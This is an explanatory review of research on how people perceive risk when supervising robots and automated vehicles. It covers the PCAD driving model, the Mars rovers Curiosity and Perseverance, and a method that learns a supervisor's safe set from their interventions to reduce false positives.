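Choosing a path is quite different from gambling with money. In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 82 people to imagine being delivery shoppers during the COVID-19 pandemic, walking from the entrance of a grocery store to the milk. Shopping quickly would earn them better ratings and tips. The participants, aged 21 to 32 and mostly engineers, completed the study online.

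Participants chose among three paths in each of nine trials. The quickest took 5 minutes and passed the largest number of sick people, the slowest took 20 minutes and passed the fewest, and the third took 10 minutes and fell between them in risk. Participants saw each path's time, the number of sick people on it, how ill those people were, and the chance that each would cough at them. The researchers deliberately left the consequences of a cough vague.

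Suresh and colleagues scored the slow path as 0, the middle one as 0.5 and the quick one as 1. They then measured how far each person's choices were from those each risk model predicted. The mean deviation was 0.4 for expected risk, 0.3 for conditional value at risk (CVaR) and 0.2 for cumulative prospect theory (CPT). No participant followed expected risk in all nine trials. They conclude that CPT captures people's decisions best.

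This conclusion is much weaker than it sounds because of how the CPT score was calculated. Each score measures how far people's choices deviate from one or more of three sets of choices: one that minimises expected risk, one that is risk-averse, and one that is insensitive to risk. The expected-risk score is the deviation from the first set alone. The CVaR score is the smaller of the deviations from the first two sets, and the CPT score is the smallest of all three, so it cannot be worse than the others, whatever people choose. Adding a random fourth set could have lowered the CPT score further but not raised it.

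The researchers chose this method because CPT can reproduce all three kinds of behaviour with suitable settings, while CVaR can reproduce two and expected risk only one. That is an advantage if the aim is to describe a varied group of people, but a flexible model needs a stricter test, such as choosing each person's best setting on some trials and predicting the rest. On its own, the risk-insensitive set had a mean deviation of 0.3, the same as the risk-averse set. The researchers say that nine trials per person are too few to compare the models explicitly.

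The study also does not support the weights in the two-route example. Under CPT, the supervisor in that example is more afraid of a rare loss, but the set of choices that distinguished CPT in the shop was insensitive to risk. The trials were also not mainly about rare events, since the chance of a cough could be anything up to 100%.

The participants also filled in a questionnaire about their attitude to risk, with statements such as "I enjoy taking risks in most aspects of my life". Their answers did not correlate with the paths they preferred (p = 0.936). With only 82 people, the study can't rule out a weak correlation of around 0.2 in either direction, but even then the questionnaire would be a poor way to decide how cautious a robot should be.

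The study announced in UC San Diego's *How Much Risk are Humans Willing to Take When Interacting With Robots?* doesn't support the announcement's claim that "humans underestimate how much risk they're willing to take". On scales from 0 to 1, the average path score exceeded the average self-rating for risk by only 0.02, which is well within chance (p = 0.544). Participants did choose more hurried paths than their answers about time pressure suggested, by 0.09 on average (p = 0.006). Even this comparison is shaky, because 0.6 on a questionnaire and 0.6 on a scale of three paths don't measure the same thing. The headline's mention of interaction with robots is also misleading, because participants chose paths for themselves and were asked about robots only at the end.

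Whether people really follow cumulative prospect theory (CPT) matters when a robot learns from their choices. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, compared learning methods based on CPT and on expected utility for robots that move among people. In preliminary experiments, the CPT method recovered the preferences of risk-sensitive users with much less error than the expected-utility method. The experiments do not show how many real supervisors are risk-sensitive in this way.

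### Risks learned from experience

Supervisors who work with a robot every day may never see a stated probability, but they know how often they have seen the robot fail. Learning about risk from experience in this way can reverse the effect of a rare event on their choices. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave each of 100 students in Haifa three of six choices between gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before making one choice that counted.

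In one problem, people chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was taken by 36% of those who read a description of the options and 72% of those who learned about them by sampling. Across the six problems, the share choosing the option with the better average differed by 36 percentage points between the groups. Every difference was in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

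Small samples explain much of this. The students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, or seven times per button, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than expected from its probability. Such shortfalls are common in small samples. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss, the expected number of losses per person is two, but about 392 people will see one or none.

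Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, trace the sampling-error explanation to Fox and Hadar but argue that it doesn't account for all of the underweighting. A record of failures across the whole fleet should correct supervisors' judgments if they merely lack data, but it may not be enough if they also discount rare failures they have seen.

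In the two-route example, an operator who watches 50 drives on the short route has a 60% chance of never seeing a loss. They may well treat the route as safe and prefer it to one that takes 15 minutes longer. A newcomer who reads "1% chance of losing the robot" may refuse the short route. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that doctors and parents disagree about vaccines for a similar reason. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after vaccination, while few doctors have seen one.

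Robot failures may be much rarer than the events in this experiment, where the smallest probability was 2.5%. The effect of small samples should be stronger for rarer events, since more people will never encounter one. But a crash that a supervisor sees may be far more memorable than a loss of 32 points, which were worth 64 cents in total.

### Risk judged by eye

Someone watching a car approach an obstacle usually has to judge the risk without a stated probability or a useful count of past crashes. Models of perceived risk in driving try to predict this judgement from what the person can see. In *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, He, Happee and Wang (2023) base their model, potential collision avoidance difficulty (PCAD), on how hard it would be to avoid a collision. They developed it for cars that drive themselves while a driver monitors them and is ready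 to take over.

PCAD takes the positions, velocities and accelerations of the driver's own car and another vehicle. It first checks whether the other vehicle is getting closer while staying in the same direction from the driver, which pilots and sailors also use as a sign of a collision course. It then finds the smallest change in the car's velocity, by braking, steering or both, that would end the danger. For example, a car travelling at 16.7 metres per second may be 50 metres behind one moving at half that speed. The driver could brake to the slower speed or add enough sideways velocity to pass, and the model uses whichever change is smaller.

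The perceived risk is then:

perceived risk = size of the velocity change × (own speed / reference speed)^α

The second factor represents the greater harm of a crash at high speed, and the researchers fit α to people's ratings.

A driver may feel uneasy behind another car even when both travel at the same speed and no collision is coming. To allow for this, PCAD adjusts the velocities before it calculates the change. It adds the effect of any current acceleration, then an "imaginary" velocity that moves the vehicles towards each other. The imaginary velocity represents the driver's concern that the other car may suddenly brake or that their own car may not hold its course exactly. In one of two datasets, these allowances for uncertainty raised the share of variation in average ratings that the model explained from 58% to 90%.

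That dataset came from a driving simulator, where cars merged in front of an automated car and braked, and participants rated the risk of each event from 0 to 10. In the other dataset, obstacles suddenly appeared in front of people driving at 25 metres per second. He and colleagues compared PCAD with three other models. They also fitted each model to one dataset and tested it on the other. The table gives the share of variation in average ratings that each model explained (adjusted R²):

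| Model | Merging | Obstacles | Merging, after fitting to obstacles | Obstacles, after fitting to merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAD | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Regression on gap and braking | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Collision probability and crash energy | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Driver's risk field | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

PCAD is the only model that does well in every column. The regression scored 0.88 and ranked the events correctly, but it got the level of risk badly wrong, typically missing individual ratings by 7.7 points on the ten-point scale. PCAD's typical error was between 2.2 and 2.4 points throughout, so it predicts the average person's rating much better than any individual's.

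#### Avoidance difficulty and collision probability

PCAD's output is a weighted change in velocity and does not directly measure how likely a crash is. If an automated car planned to brake late but would almost certainly stop in time, its planner would calculate a low collision probability, while a passenger would see that the car still had to lose a lot of speed. Conversely, a car on an empty road with hidden ice needs no change in velocity to avoid another vehicle, so PCAD assigns it no risk.

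He et al. argue that avoidance difficulty is closer than collision probability to what drivers perceive, because drivers cannot keep track of the probabilities of infrequent events. Their data support this less firmly than the table suggests. In the merging data, the model based on collision probability explained the average ratings equally well, though with a larger error. In the obstacle data, that model needed a different formula for stationary objects, so the researchers in effect tested two models under one name.

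The obstacle data have a further problem, which is that participants did not rate risk. *Quantifying the Individual Differences of Driver' Risk Perception* (Chen, Lan and colleagues, 2022) describes the same experiment and reports that participants were asked how much steering they thought they needed. That is almost a direct question about avoidance difficulty, so we would expect a model of avoidance difficulty to fit the answers. The merging ratings are better evidence about perceived risk because they did concern risk, and two of the three rival models explained as much of the variation in those ratings as PCAD did.

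PCAD has so far dealt with only one other vehicle or obstacle at a time. It also seems unsuited to planetary rovers, because a rover moving at a few centimetres per second can always avoid a rock with a small change in velocity, and the model has no term for soft sand.

People watching a machine can also feel uneasy because, unlike its planner, they don't know what it will do next. *Navigating uncertainty* (Cooke, Lingam et al., 2026) reviews research on this and concludes that the mathematical risk measures used in robotics connect poorly with the uncertainty people feel. A planner that minimised distance would choose a straight line, but in one study the review describes, people found a delivery drone less predictable and trusted it less when it approached in a straight line than when it followed a curve.

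### How perceived risk changes during a drive

People who rate an experience afterwards tend to give most weight to its striking moments and little to how long it lasted. They can therefore rank routes differently from a planner that adds up the risk of every step. Suppose one route has a corner with a 0.5% risk and is otherwise safe, while another has 100 steps with a risk of 0.02% each. The second route's total risk is about 2%, four times that of the first, but a supervisor who remembers the corner may call the first more dangerous.

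In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how perceived risk rises and falls within an event. They showed 2,164 people short video clips of automated driving on a motorway and asked them to rate the most dangerous moment in each clip. From 141,628 ratings, they inferred a continuous curve of perceived risk for each of 105 events. Clips with similar peaks could differ considerably in how long perceived risk stayed high, which a single rating doesn't measure.

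The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the curves from the vehicles' movements. The network relied more on cues of conflict with the other vehicle while perceived risk was rising, and cues of stability regained importance as it fell. If people weigh the cues in the same way, a fixed formula for perceived risk will be wrong for part of every event. But the analysis shows which cues help a network predict the ratings, and the viewers may have used others.

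In most events, the curves rose around the other vehicle's manoeuvre and fell more slowly than they had risen. This pattern is partly due to the method, which built every curve from components that rise quickly and decline slowly. The researchers based those shapes on continuous ratings from a separate simulator study. They held back nine events from that study as a check, and the inferred curves typically differed from the continuous ratings by 0.29 points out of 10. All nine involved a car merging and braking, so the check doesn't cover the other kinds of event.

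### Differences between people

An average curve or weight may describe few actual supervisors. The regression model in the PCAD comparison gives some idea of which differences matter in merging traffic. In the model's original form, halving the smallest gap to the car ahead raises the predicted risk rating by about 1.7 points out of 10. Holding a driving licence for twenty years lowers it by about 0.8, and it is about 0.5 higher for women than for men.

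Chen and colleagues went further and fitted a separate model to each of the eight drivers in the obstacle experiment. For each obstacle, the model imagines a collision, estimates the damage, and reduces it according to how far away the obstacle is in space and time. Each driver has four settings:

- how many seconds ahead the driver looks
- how seriously the driver takes potential damage
- how quickly concern fades for collisions further in the future
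- how quickly it fades for objects further to the side.

The model explained 93% of the variation in how far the drivers turned the wheel and 88% of the variation in their spoken answers. The researchers fitted and tested it on the same data, so these figures show that four settings can describe a driver but don't show whether they can predict what the driver will do elsewhere.

The drivers differed most over objects that they would pass closely without hitting. One was almost indifferent to anything more than a metre to the side, while two others kept well clear. For objects between 0.2 and 1 metre away, the risk implied by their steering differed by more than 40 percentage points on the model's scale. The same passing distance could therefore seem wasteful to one supervisor and reckless to another. The drivers also took account of obstacles nearly 6 seconds ahead on average in their spoken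 answers, but only about 4 seconds ahead in their immediate steering.

Two people can also respond differently to the same stated probability. In a pilot study by Lin, Yang and colleagues (*Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2025), 10 people reached for a target while holding a robot's handle. The robot either helped or pushed sideways, and a screen showed the chance of a push, from 10% to 90%. Before each movement, participants could relax or brace against a push. Some braced more often as the chance rose, while others braced almost regardless of it.

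Lin and colleagues interpret constant bracing as strong risk aversion, but it could also be a sensible choice for someone who finds bracing easy. In their model, a person braces when the effort is less than the weight they give to a push multiplied by the difference in value between success and failure. If the effort is less than a tenth of that difference, bracing is worthwhile at a 10% chance of a push, even if the person doesn't distort the probability. Likewise, a supervisor who always steps in may be exaggerating the risk or may find stepping in easy.

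How cautious a person is in one situation poorly predicts how cautious they will be in another. Tversky and Kahneman found no general trait of risk aversion among the students they studied, which fits the failure of the questionnaire in the grocery-store study. When the students valued the same gambles again several days later, the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.55. A planner's estimate of a supervisor's risk tolerance from one session might therefore be noticeably wrong in the next.

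## How damage to a Mars rover changed its operators' judgement of risk

Most experiments on perceived risk last an hour or two, and the participants have little to lose. By contrast, the operators of NASA's Curiosity rover have spent years judging routes for a machine that nobody can repair. Curiosity landed on Mars in August 2012. The following year, its operators found damage to the wheels and changed how they drove it.

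### Scripted and autonomous driving

Because of the signal delay, Curiosity's operators send its commands in advance and cannot intervene during a drive. In *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years*, Rankin, Maimone and colleagues describe how specialists called rover planners set limits for each drive, for example on tilt and wheel slip. The rover stops by itself if it exceeds one. These limits apply to quantities the rover can measure, whereas a risk bound would limit the probability of failure.

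In about two thirds of Curiosity's first 738 drives, the planners scripted every arc and turn. In the others, they set at least one waypoint and chose how the rover should reach it. On directed and guarded drives, the rover heads straight for the waypoint, but on a guarded drive it also checks its images for hazards and stops if it finds one. Only autonomous navigation (AutoNav) lets the rover find its own way around the hazards it detects.

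AutoNav uses stereo images to map the nearby ground in cells 40 cm across. After each step, it updates the map and picks another safe step that brings the rover closer to its goal. If no step meets its safety threshold, the rover stops. AutoNav accounts for the shape of the ground but doesn't predict how much the wheels will slip. It is useful mainly because it can continue a drive over ground the planners haven't seen.

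### Cracks in the wheels

*Assessing Mars Curiosity Rover Wheel Damage*, by Rankin, Patel and colleagues, reports that cracks began to appear at an alarming rate about 14 months into the surface mission. Images taken after 727 metres of driving had shown only a few pinholes. After 4.4 km of a mission meant to cover at least 20 km, two wheels had medium-sized holes.

The skin between the raised cleats on Curiosity's wheels is aluminium 0.75 mm thick, the thinnest the makers could machine, which the designers accepted to save weight. It was damaged by pointed rocks embedded in the ground, which earlier rovers had not met at their landing sites. The rover's control software made the damage worse by turning all the wheels at the same speed whatever the terrain. When one wheel met a rock that wouldn't move, the others kept pushing it onto the point. NASA's *Premature Wear of the MSL Wheels*, a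 lessons-learned entry, suggests that tests before launch had not adequately simulated the loads and terrain on Mars.

Planners could not find these rocks on a map because the rocks were about 5 cm tall and each pixel in the images from orbit covered 25 cm, as rover driver Matt Heverly explained in Mobility Engineering's *Top Speed on Mars*. AutoNav probably couldn't help much either, given the size of its map cells. It could rate a path as safe because nothing on it would block the rover, even though the path was slowly destroying the wheels.

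### What the operators changed

Stimpson, Tucker and colleagues, in *Modeling risk perception for mars rover supervisory control*, compared how people supervised Curiosity before and after they discovered the damage. The researchers identified four aspects of operations that were sensitive to changes in perceived risk:

- how far the rover drove
- how often operators used AutoNav
- how heavily they weighted the risk of the terrain
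- high-level mission planning.

The Rover Risk Perception Model relates these factors to an increase in perceived risk. But operations are only indirect evidence of what people perceive. An operator who stops using AutoNav may think the ground is more dangerous than before, or may think the danger is unchanged but be less willing to take the risk with wheels that are already cracked. The rover was also moving into new terrain, so comparing earlier and later drives cannot isolate the effect of discovering the damage.

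According to JPL's engineering papers, the operators limited drives to ground that the planners could assess in advance, usually less than 30 metres. Beyond that distance, the planners had difficulty picking out dangerous rocks in the rover's images. Shorter drives don't reduce the total distance to be covered, so this limit could protect the wheels only by letting people choose the rover's route.

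The team formally restricted AutoNav in January 2014 and did not allow it on all types of terrain again until August 2017. Curiosity still used AutoNav in June 2014 for the last 25 metres of a 142.5-metre drive, the longest of its first seven years. Rankin, Maimone and colleagues explain in *Driving Curiosity* that when the team was worried about the wheels, it might choose a guarded drive across a small unseen patch as a compromise. The team trusted the rover to check a path for hazards but did not want it to find a new path.

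The planners changed the long-term route to reach gentler ground without adding much distance. One of the mission's leaders told Leonard David of Space.com that they were looking for a thin covering of sand, or at least softer rock. Project scientist John Grotzinger told David that the damage depended more on the type of terrain than on the distance driven.

### How much of the caution was justified

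The first reaction seems well founded. The wheels had developed holes in less than a quarter of the distance they were meant to last, and the operators had learned that AutoNav did not account for the cause. An unbiased person would have trusted AutoNav less on that kind of ground.

Later results suggest that the danger was smaller than the team had expected. JPL had assembled 13 specialists to investigate the damage. One prediction was that a single wheel would have 14 broken cleats after 24 km, but the worst wheel had three after 26.3 km. Tests had also suggested that the third cleat on a wheel would break 3.6 km after the first, but it took 9.2 km.

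The operators' caution helped keep the number of broken cleats low, so the low number doesn't prove that they were too cautious. Rankin, Patel and colleagues consider steering around sharp rocks the most effective measure for protecting the wheels. In April 2017, the team also adopted software that adjusts each wheel's speed to the ground, so that the other wheels no longer force a climbing wheel against a rock. The rover had meanwhile moved onto softer bedrock, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't easily separate the effect of the software from that of the easier terrain.

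The predictions also look less pessimistic if one measures the length of the cracks. In tests, a wheel had on average 3,200 mm of cracks by the time its third cleat broke. By August 2021, three of Curiosity's wheels had between 2,950 and 3,466 mm, but only one of them had three broken cleats. The skin had cracked about as much as in the tests, although fewer cleats had broken.

The terrain ratings provide better evidence of an overestimate. In October 2015, the team began to rate types of ground from 1 to 10 for the damage they would do to the wheels, using tests on Earth and measurements from Mars. It revised the ratings in August 2017, after another 6 km of driving:

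| Terrain | First rating | Revised rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sandy ripples | 1 | 1 |
| Murray Formation (hard, smooth rock) | 6–10 | 2–6 |
| Hard ground with patches of sand | 6–7 | 4–5 |
| Hard ground with embedded rocks | 7–9 | 4–7 |
| Hard ground with many embedded rocks | 7–10 | 5–8 |
| Fields of loose or embedded rocks | 4–9 | 4–9 |

No rating rose. The rating for the Murray Formation, where Curiosity did most of its driving between the two ratings, fell the most. The team may have been too pessimistic about rock it didn't yet know well. But careful driving reduces damage on any ground, so the first ratings might have been about right for a rover driven without care. Another attempt to improve the ratings in 2019 failed, and the team stopped using them to predict damage.

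The restriction on AutoNav may also have lasted too long. By late 2016, the damage rate had fallen so much that the team photographed the wheels far less often, but it kept the restriction for about nine more months. The team had some reason to wait, because the new wheel software was not yet in regular use and the first two broken cleats were discovered in March 2017. It lifted the restriction five months later, whereas operators reacting only to the sight of damage would have been more likely to tighten it.

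The initial restrictions seem justified by the evidence, while the high risk ratings for unfamiliar rock seem the most likely to have been excessive. Nobody can say how much of the change went beyond the evidence without knowing how the wheels would have held up under the old way of driving.

#### The costs of avoiding one hazard

Worry about the wheels led the operators to prefer soft ground, which has its own dangers. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (Lamarre and Kelly, 2024) describes Curiosity's entry into Hidden Valley, a large field of sand ripples, in August 2014. The wheels slipped much more than they had on earlier ripples, with slip reaching 77.5% on one drive. The rover took several days to get back to the entrance, and the team decided to avoid large ripple fields in future. Later terrain ratings still gave sandy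 ripples a 1, the safest score, because they covered only wheel damage. A planner that relied on these ratings alone would have sent the rover back into the sand.

Caution also takes time. *How Mars rover drivers navigate the Red Planet* (Astronomy, 2021) describes drivers simulating a difficult manoeuvre up to 20 times before sending it to the rover. In the article, the former driver Scott Maxwell estimates that a mistake that wastes one day on Mars costs some $4 million, about as much as a driver earns in a career. By his estimate, a day lost to needless caution costs just as much, but it is much harder to recognise as a mistake. Lamarre and Kelly cite a finding that 48% of the days in three of Curiosity's science campaigns contributed little to the mission's objectives, though cautious driving is only one of many possible reasons.

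### Drives that the rover stopped

In its first seven years, Curiosity attempted 738 drives and completed 622. Its fault protection, the software that enforces the limits, prevented or stopped the other 116. The rover still covered 91.7% of the planned distance, and Rankin, Maimone and colleagues consider losing the rest acceptable for the sake of safety.

The 116 cases are a poor measure of danger. In 26 of them, the rover ran out of time, as the planners had expected. AutoNav drives often end this way because the planners let the rover go as far as it can before a set hour. In 14 more, the rover had not stowed its robotic arm. Only 63 involved the safety of the driving itself. The most common reasons were a suspension angle beyond its limit (13 cases) and too much wheel slip (11). In seven cases, the rover found no path that it rated as safe.

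As with human interventions, the figures don't show how many of the stops were unnecessary, but at least one was justified. In June 2018, Curiosity stopped on a steep slope because its wheels were slipping by 64.8%. The operators raised the slip limit to 90% and tried again the next day. The slip reached 98.7% and the rover made no forward progress, which showed that the operators had been too optimistic about that slope.

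This case also shows that the rover's caution came from its human planners, who generally kept the limits conservative and relaxed them when a simulation of the drive showed they needed to. When the rover stopped, it was therefore often applying a person's judgement from the day before to conditions that person hadn't foreseen.

### A tool for rating terrain and suggesting paths

Stimpson and colleagues propose using either new technology and decision aids or different training to help operators anchor their sense of risk appropriately. Two of them, Masahiro Ono and Amanda Steffy, had already worked on such an aid at JPL. *Risk-Aware Planetary Rover Operation* (Ono, Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) presents a tool for operators on Earth that identifies hazards, evaluates their risks and suggests safe paths.

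Tech Briefs describes the tool's two parts. The first classifies the ground in images and looks for hazards such as pointed rocks and soft soil. Its developers trained it on more than 65 expert-labelled examples. The second searches for paths, taking into account the type of terrain, the rover's tilt, where its wheels will go and how uncertain its position is. It offers several paths for the operators to choose from.

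This could narrow the gap between planner and supervisor because the tool takes account of sharp rocks, which AutoNav did not, and lets operators compare several options instead of accepting or rejecting one. But the classifier is trained on human judgement. If the experts had become too wary of a certain kind of rock after the wheel damage, the tool would also overestimate the danger of those rocks, and its agreement with the operators would not be evidence about the real risk. The developers predicted that the tool would reduce costs, mental effort and the risk of losing a rover, but confirming this would require a trial with operators.

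### Perseverance and the route around Séítah

NASA's next rover, Perseverance, landed in February 2021 with wheel skin more than twice as thick as Curiosity's. It had no wheel damage after its first eight months. Early in the mission, its operators had to decide whether to drive about a kilometre through Séítah, a rugged formation, or take an easier route around it that was twice as long.

Perseverance's team chose to go around, and Lamarre and Kelly explain that the team also expected this to be faster, because the rover could use autonomous navigation there. In the earlier example of the two routes, the safer one took 15 minutes longer. The team was confident mainly because autonomous drives over similar ground had succeeded. That experience increased their trust in the successor to AutoNav, the system that Curiosity's team had learned to trust less.

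The experiments on learning from experience showed that a run of successes is weaker evidence than it feels, because a rare failure may not have happened yet. The team also didn't drive the direct route for comparison, so the time saving is still an estimate.

### How far Perseverance plans its own drives

Perseverance now does most of its driving with a newer system, Enhanced Autonomous Navigation (ENav). Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* reports that ENav can detect hazards up to 15 metres ahead and plan around them. A paper quoted in IFLScience's *Sol 1540 NASA Releases Video of Perseverance Rover's Record-Breaking Drive on Mars* reports that the rover had used ENav to evaluate the terrain on about 90% of the 32.1 km it had driven by October 2024.

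Drives have become much longer. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) describes a drive of 411.7 metres in a single day, nearly three times as long as Curiosity's longest drive in its first seven years. CBS News' *Perseverance Mars rover sets new driving record on surface of another world* reports that in October 2026 Perseverance also set the record for total distance driven on another planet.

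Human planners have normally set the rover's waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and ENav finds a way between them, so the figure of 90% does not mean that the rover decides where to go. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes another system, the On Board Planner, but it schedules the rover's activities to save time and energy.

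The exceptions are the two drives of December 2025, for which a Claude model drafted the waypoints. NASA JPL says the model looked for features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples in orbital images. The model built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work.

According to Anthropic, the human planners made only minor changes, such as dividing the route between sand ripples into smaller segments. They were attending to the kind of ground on which Curiosity's wheels had slipped in Hidden Valley, but they also had better images of it than the model did, so the change isn't evidence that they were more fearful. JPL's engineers estimate that drafting routes this way will halve the planning time. Two drives are a small basis for that estimate, and they give little evidence of how often the model would miss a hazard. Perseverance drove the corrected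 route, so nobody knows whether it would have got through the corridor on the original one.

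## Why supervisors stop robots that were safe

Some false positive interventions happen because a supervisor expects a robot to start turning earlier than it needs to. McPherson and colleagues modeled this expectation mathematically and used the model to change how simulated robots avoid obstacles.

### The robot's safe set

A robot's crash can become inevitable before it happens. A car heading for a wall at 100 km/h from two metres away is still intact, but no driver could prevent the crash. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) distinguish the failure set, which contains the states where the robot has already failed, from the larger set of states from which failure is inevitable. The safe set contains every state outside this larger set. A state includes the robot's heading as well as its position, so the same spot can be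 safe for a robot driving away from the wall and unsafe for one driving towards it.

Reachability analysis calculates the safe set from a model of how the robot moves. It treats the problem as a game in which the robot steers away from the obstacles while disturbances such as wind push it towards them. For each state x, the result is a value V(x). If the analyst measures danger by distance, V(x) is the smallest clearance the robot would have if it began its best avoiding manoeuvre at once. A negative value means a collision, so:

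safe set = all states x with V(x) ≥ 0

Take a car that travels at 3 units per second and can turn by at most 1 radian per second, as the robots in the experiment did. Its tightest circle has a radius R of 3 units. If the car is heading straight for the centre of a round obstacle with radius r, the latest point at which it can turn and still miss is at this distance from the centre:

D = √(r² + 2Rr)

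For an obstacle with a radius of 1 unit, D is about 2.65 units. A car that could turn at only 0.75 radians per second would have to start turning 3 units away.

A robot can use its safe set as a safety filter, which *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes as an automated process that changes a planned action only when the action would compromise future safety. Inside the set, the robot follows whatever route its planner selects. At the boundary, the filter takes over and steers the robot away from danger. This restricts the planner as little as possible, but the robot may turn at the last moment.

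### The supervisor's safe set

In the model by McPherson and colleagues, the supervisor works like a safety filter that uses a different idea of how the robot moves. The supervisor has an internal value function, V_S, and may also want some clearance to spare, a margin μ. The supervisor's set is then:

supervisor's safe set = all states x with V_S(x) ≥ μ

The supervisor intervenes when the robot reaches the edge of this set. If the robot is still inside its own safe set and has detected the obstacle, the intervention is a false positive. This can happen wherever V_S(x) ≤ μ but V(x) > 0.

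Suppose the supervisor of the car above believes it can turn at only 0.75 radians per second, and wants a clearance of 0.2 units. The supervisor will step in when the car is about 3.3 units from the obstacle's centre. The car was going to turn at 2.65 units and would have missed the obstacle.

In the model, the supervisor may stop a robot too early but never lets one leave the true safe set. The model therefore doesn't cover a supervisor who overestimates the robot's agility and steps in too late. In a noisy version, the intervention point varies between occasions, since people misjudge distances and react at different speeds.

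### Estimating the set from interventions

Nobody can observe a supervisor's internal set directly, but past interventions give clues to where its edge lies. McPherson and colleagues start with a library of candidate models of the robot, each with a different maximum turn rate. For each candidate, they calculate the value V(xⱼ) at every state xⱼ where the person intervened. They assume that these values follow a bell curve around the person's margin. With p interventions, the most likely margin and spread are:

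μ = (1/p) × the sum of all V(xⱼ)

σ² = (1/p) × the sum of all (V(xⱼ) − μ)²

The method then picks the candidate turn rate under which the observed interventions are most likely. With the best-fitting μ and σ, the likelihood is (2πeσ²)^(−p/2), which is largest when σ is smallest. The chosen turn rate is therefore the one that makes the person's interventions most consistent with a single margin.

For example, a supervisor might step in when a car heading for the obstacle's centre is 3.6 units away, and when a car heading half a unit to one side of the centre is 2.6 units away. If the cars turn at 1 radian per second, the first would have cleared the obstacle by 0.69 units and the second by 0.36, so the margins are inconsistent. At 0.5 radians per second, both would have just grazed the obstacle. The method would therefore estimate that the supervisor wants no margin and believes the cars turn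 at 0.5 radians per second.

The spreads aren't strictly comparable across candidates. In the head-on case, a spread of 0.1 units in stopping distance becomes a spread in clearance of about 0.08 units for the more agile car and 0.05 for the clumsier one. The method may therefore be biased towards the conclusion that people think robots are clumsy.

The estimate also attributes all caution to the turn rate and the margin. Someone who knows exactly how the robot turns but doubts that it has detected the obstacle will also step in early. *MILE* (2025), a later method for learning from interventions, includes the person's prediction of what the robot will do, whereas a safe set depends on what the robot could do. Which of these beliefs caused the caution may not matter if the robot only has to avoid alarming its supervisor, but a designer who wants to correct the belief needs to know, because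 practice at driving the robot won't reassure someone who doubts its sensors.

Independent evidence suggests that people act on mistaken ideas of how things move. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) reports a user experiment in which players' inferred beliefs about a game's dynamics explained their actions better than the real dynamics did. Players did better when the researchers translated their controls to suit the real dynamics. But these players were steering, and supervisors may simulate a robot's motion differently when they only watch.

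### How staying inside the set exposes failures

McPherson and colleagues address this problem by replacing the robot's own safe set in the filter with an estimate of the supervisor's safe set, so the robot turns where the supervisor expects it to.

Having robots turn at the edge of the supervisor's set also helps when they sometimes fail to detect obstacles. A robot that crosses that edge must have missed the obstacle, so intervening can't be a false positive. With the standard set, a robot that has detected the obstacle and one that hasn't are both still driving straight at this point, so the supervisor can't tell them apart.

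The researchers' proof requires an exact estimate of the set and a supervisor who always steps in at the same point. If the supervisor's intervention point varies, a robot that turns at the average point will turn too late about half the time. Moving the turning point outward by two standard deviations would avoid more than 97% of the states at which the supervisor had intervened, but the robot would take a wider detour around every obstacle.

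### The experiment

McPherson and colleagues tested the remedy with 12 people aged 18 to 29. Each participant spent a minute steering a simulated robot with the keyboard to learn how it moved. They then watched robots drive towards obstacles and chose when to intervene. The researchers used these choices to estimate each person's safe set.

In the last phase, participants supervised teams of robots crossing a screen with ten obstacles. The robots detected and avoided an obstacle 80% of the time, and the participant had to catch the other 20% by watching how they moved. Clicking on an obstacle removed it, but a new one then appeared elsewhere, so nobody could simply clear the screen. Each participant supervised teams that used three different safe sets:

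- the standard set, which the researchers calculated from the robots' true dynamics
- the learned set, which they estimated from that participant's own interventions
- the conservative set, which used the true dynamics but doubled the effective size of the obstacles.

The researchers counted a false positive whenever a participant removed an obstacle that all nearby robots had detected. To predict how the three sets would compare, they also counted how many of the 440 interventions from the second phase fell inside each set, where a robot using that set would not yet have begun to turn.

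| Safe set | Earlier interventions inside the set | Predicted false positives, relative to standard | False positives per trial | Observed, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 397 | 100% | 12.54 | 100% |
| Learned | 220 | 55% | 7.31 | 58% |
| Conservative | 115 | 29% | 4.68 | 37% |

The learned set reduced false positives by 42% compared with the standard set (p = 0.0328), and the conservative set reduced them by 63% (p < 0.01). The difference between the learned and conservative sets was not significant. The predictions were fairly accurate, but the prediction for the learned set is a weak test of the estimated turn rates. The learned set's boundary runs through the average of each person's interventions, so about half of those interventions should fall inside it whichever turn rate the method chooses.

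The analysis covered 11 people. The researchers excluded anyone whose interventions implied that a robot could turn later than it really could, which presumably explains why one participant is missing. The results therefore apply to supervisors who are more cautious than the robot, not to those who trust it too much.

#### Personal fit or earlier turning

These results support making robots turn before their supervisors become alarmed, but they provide much less support for fitting the turning point to each person. A designer who knew nothing about the supervisor and doubled the size of every obstacle would have prevented at least as many false positives.

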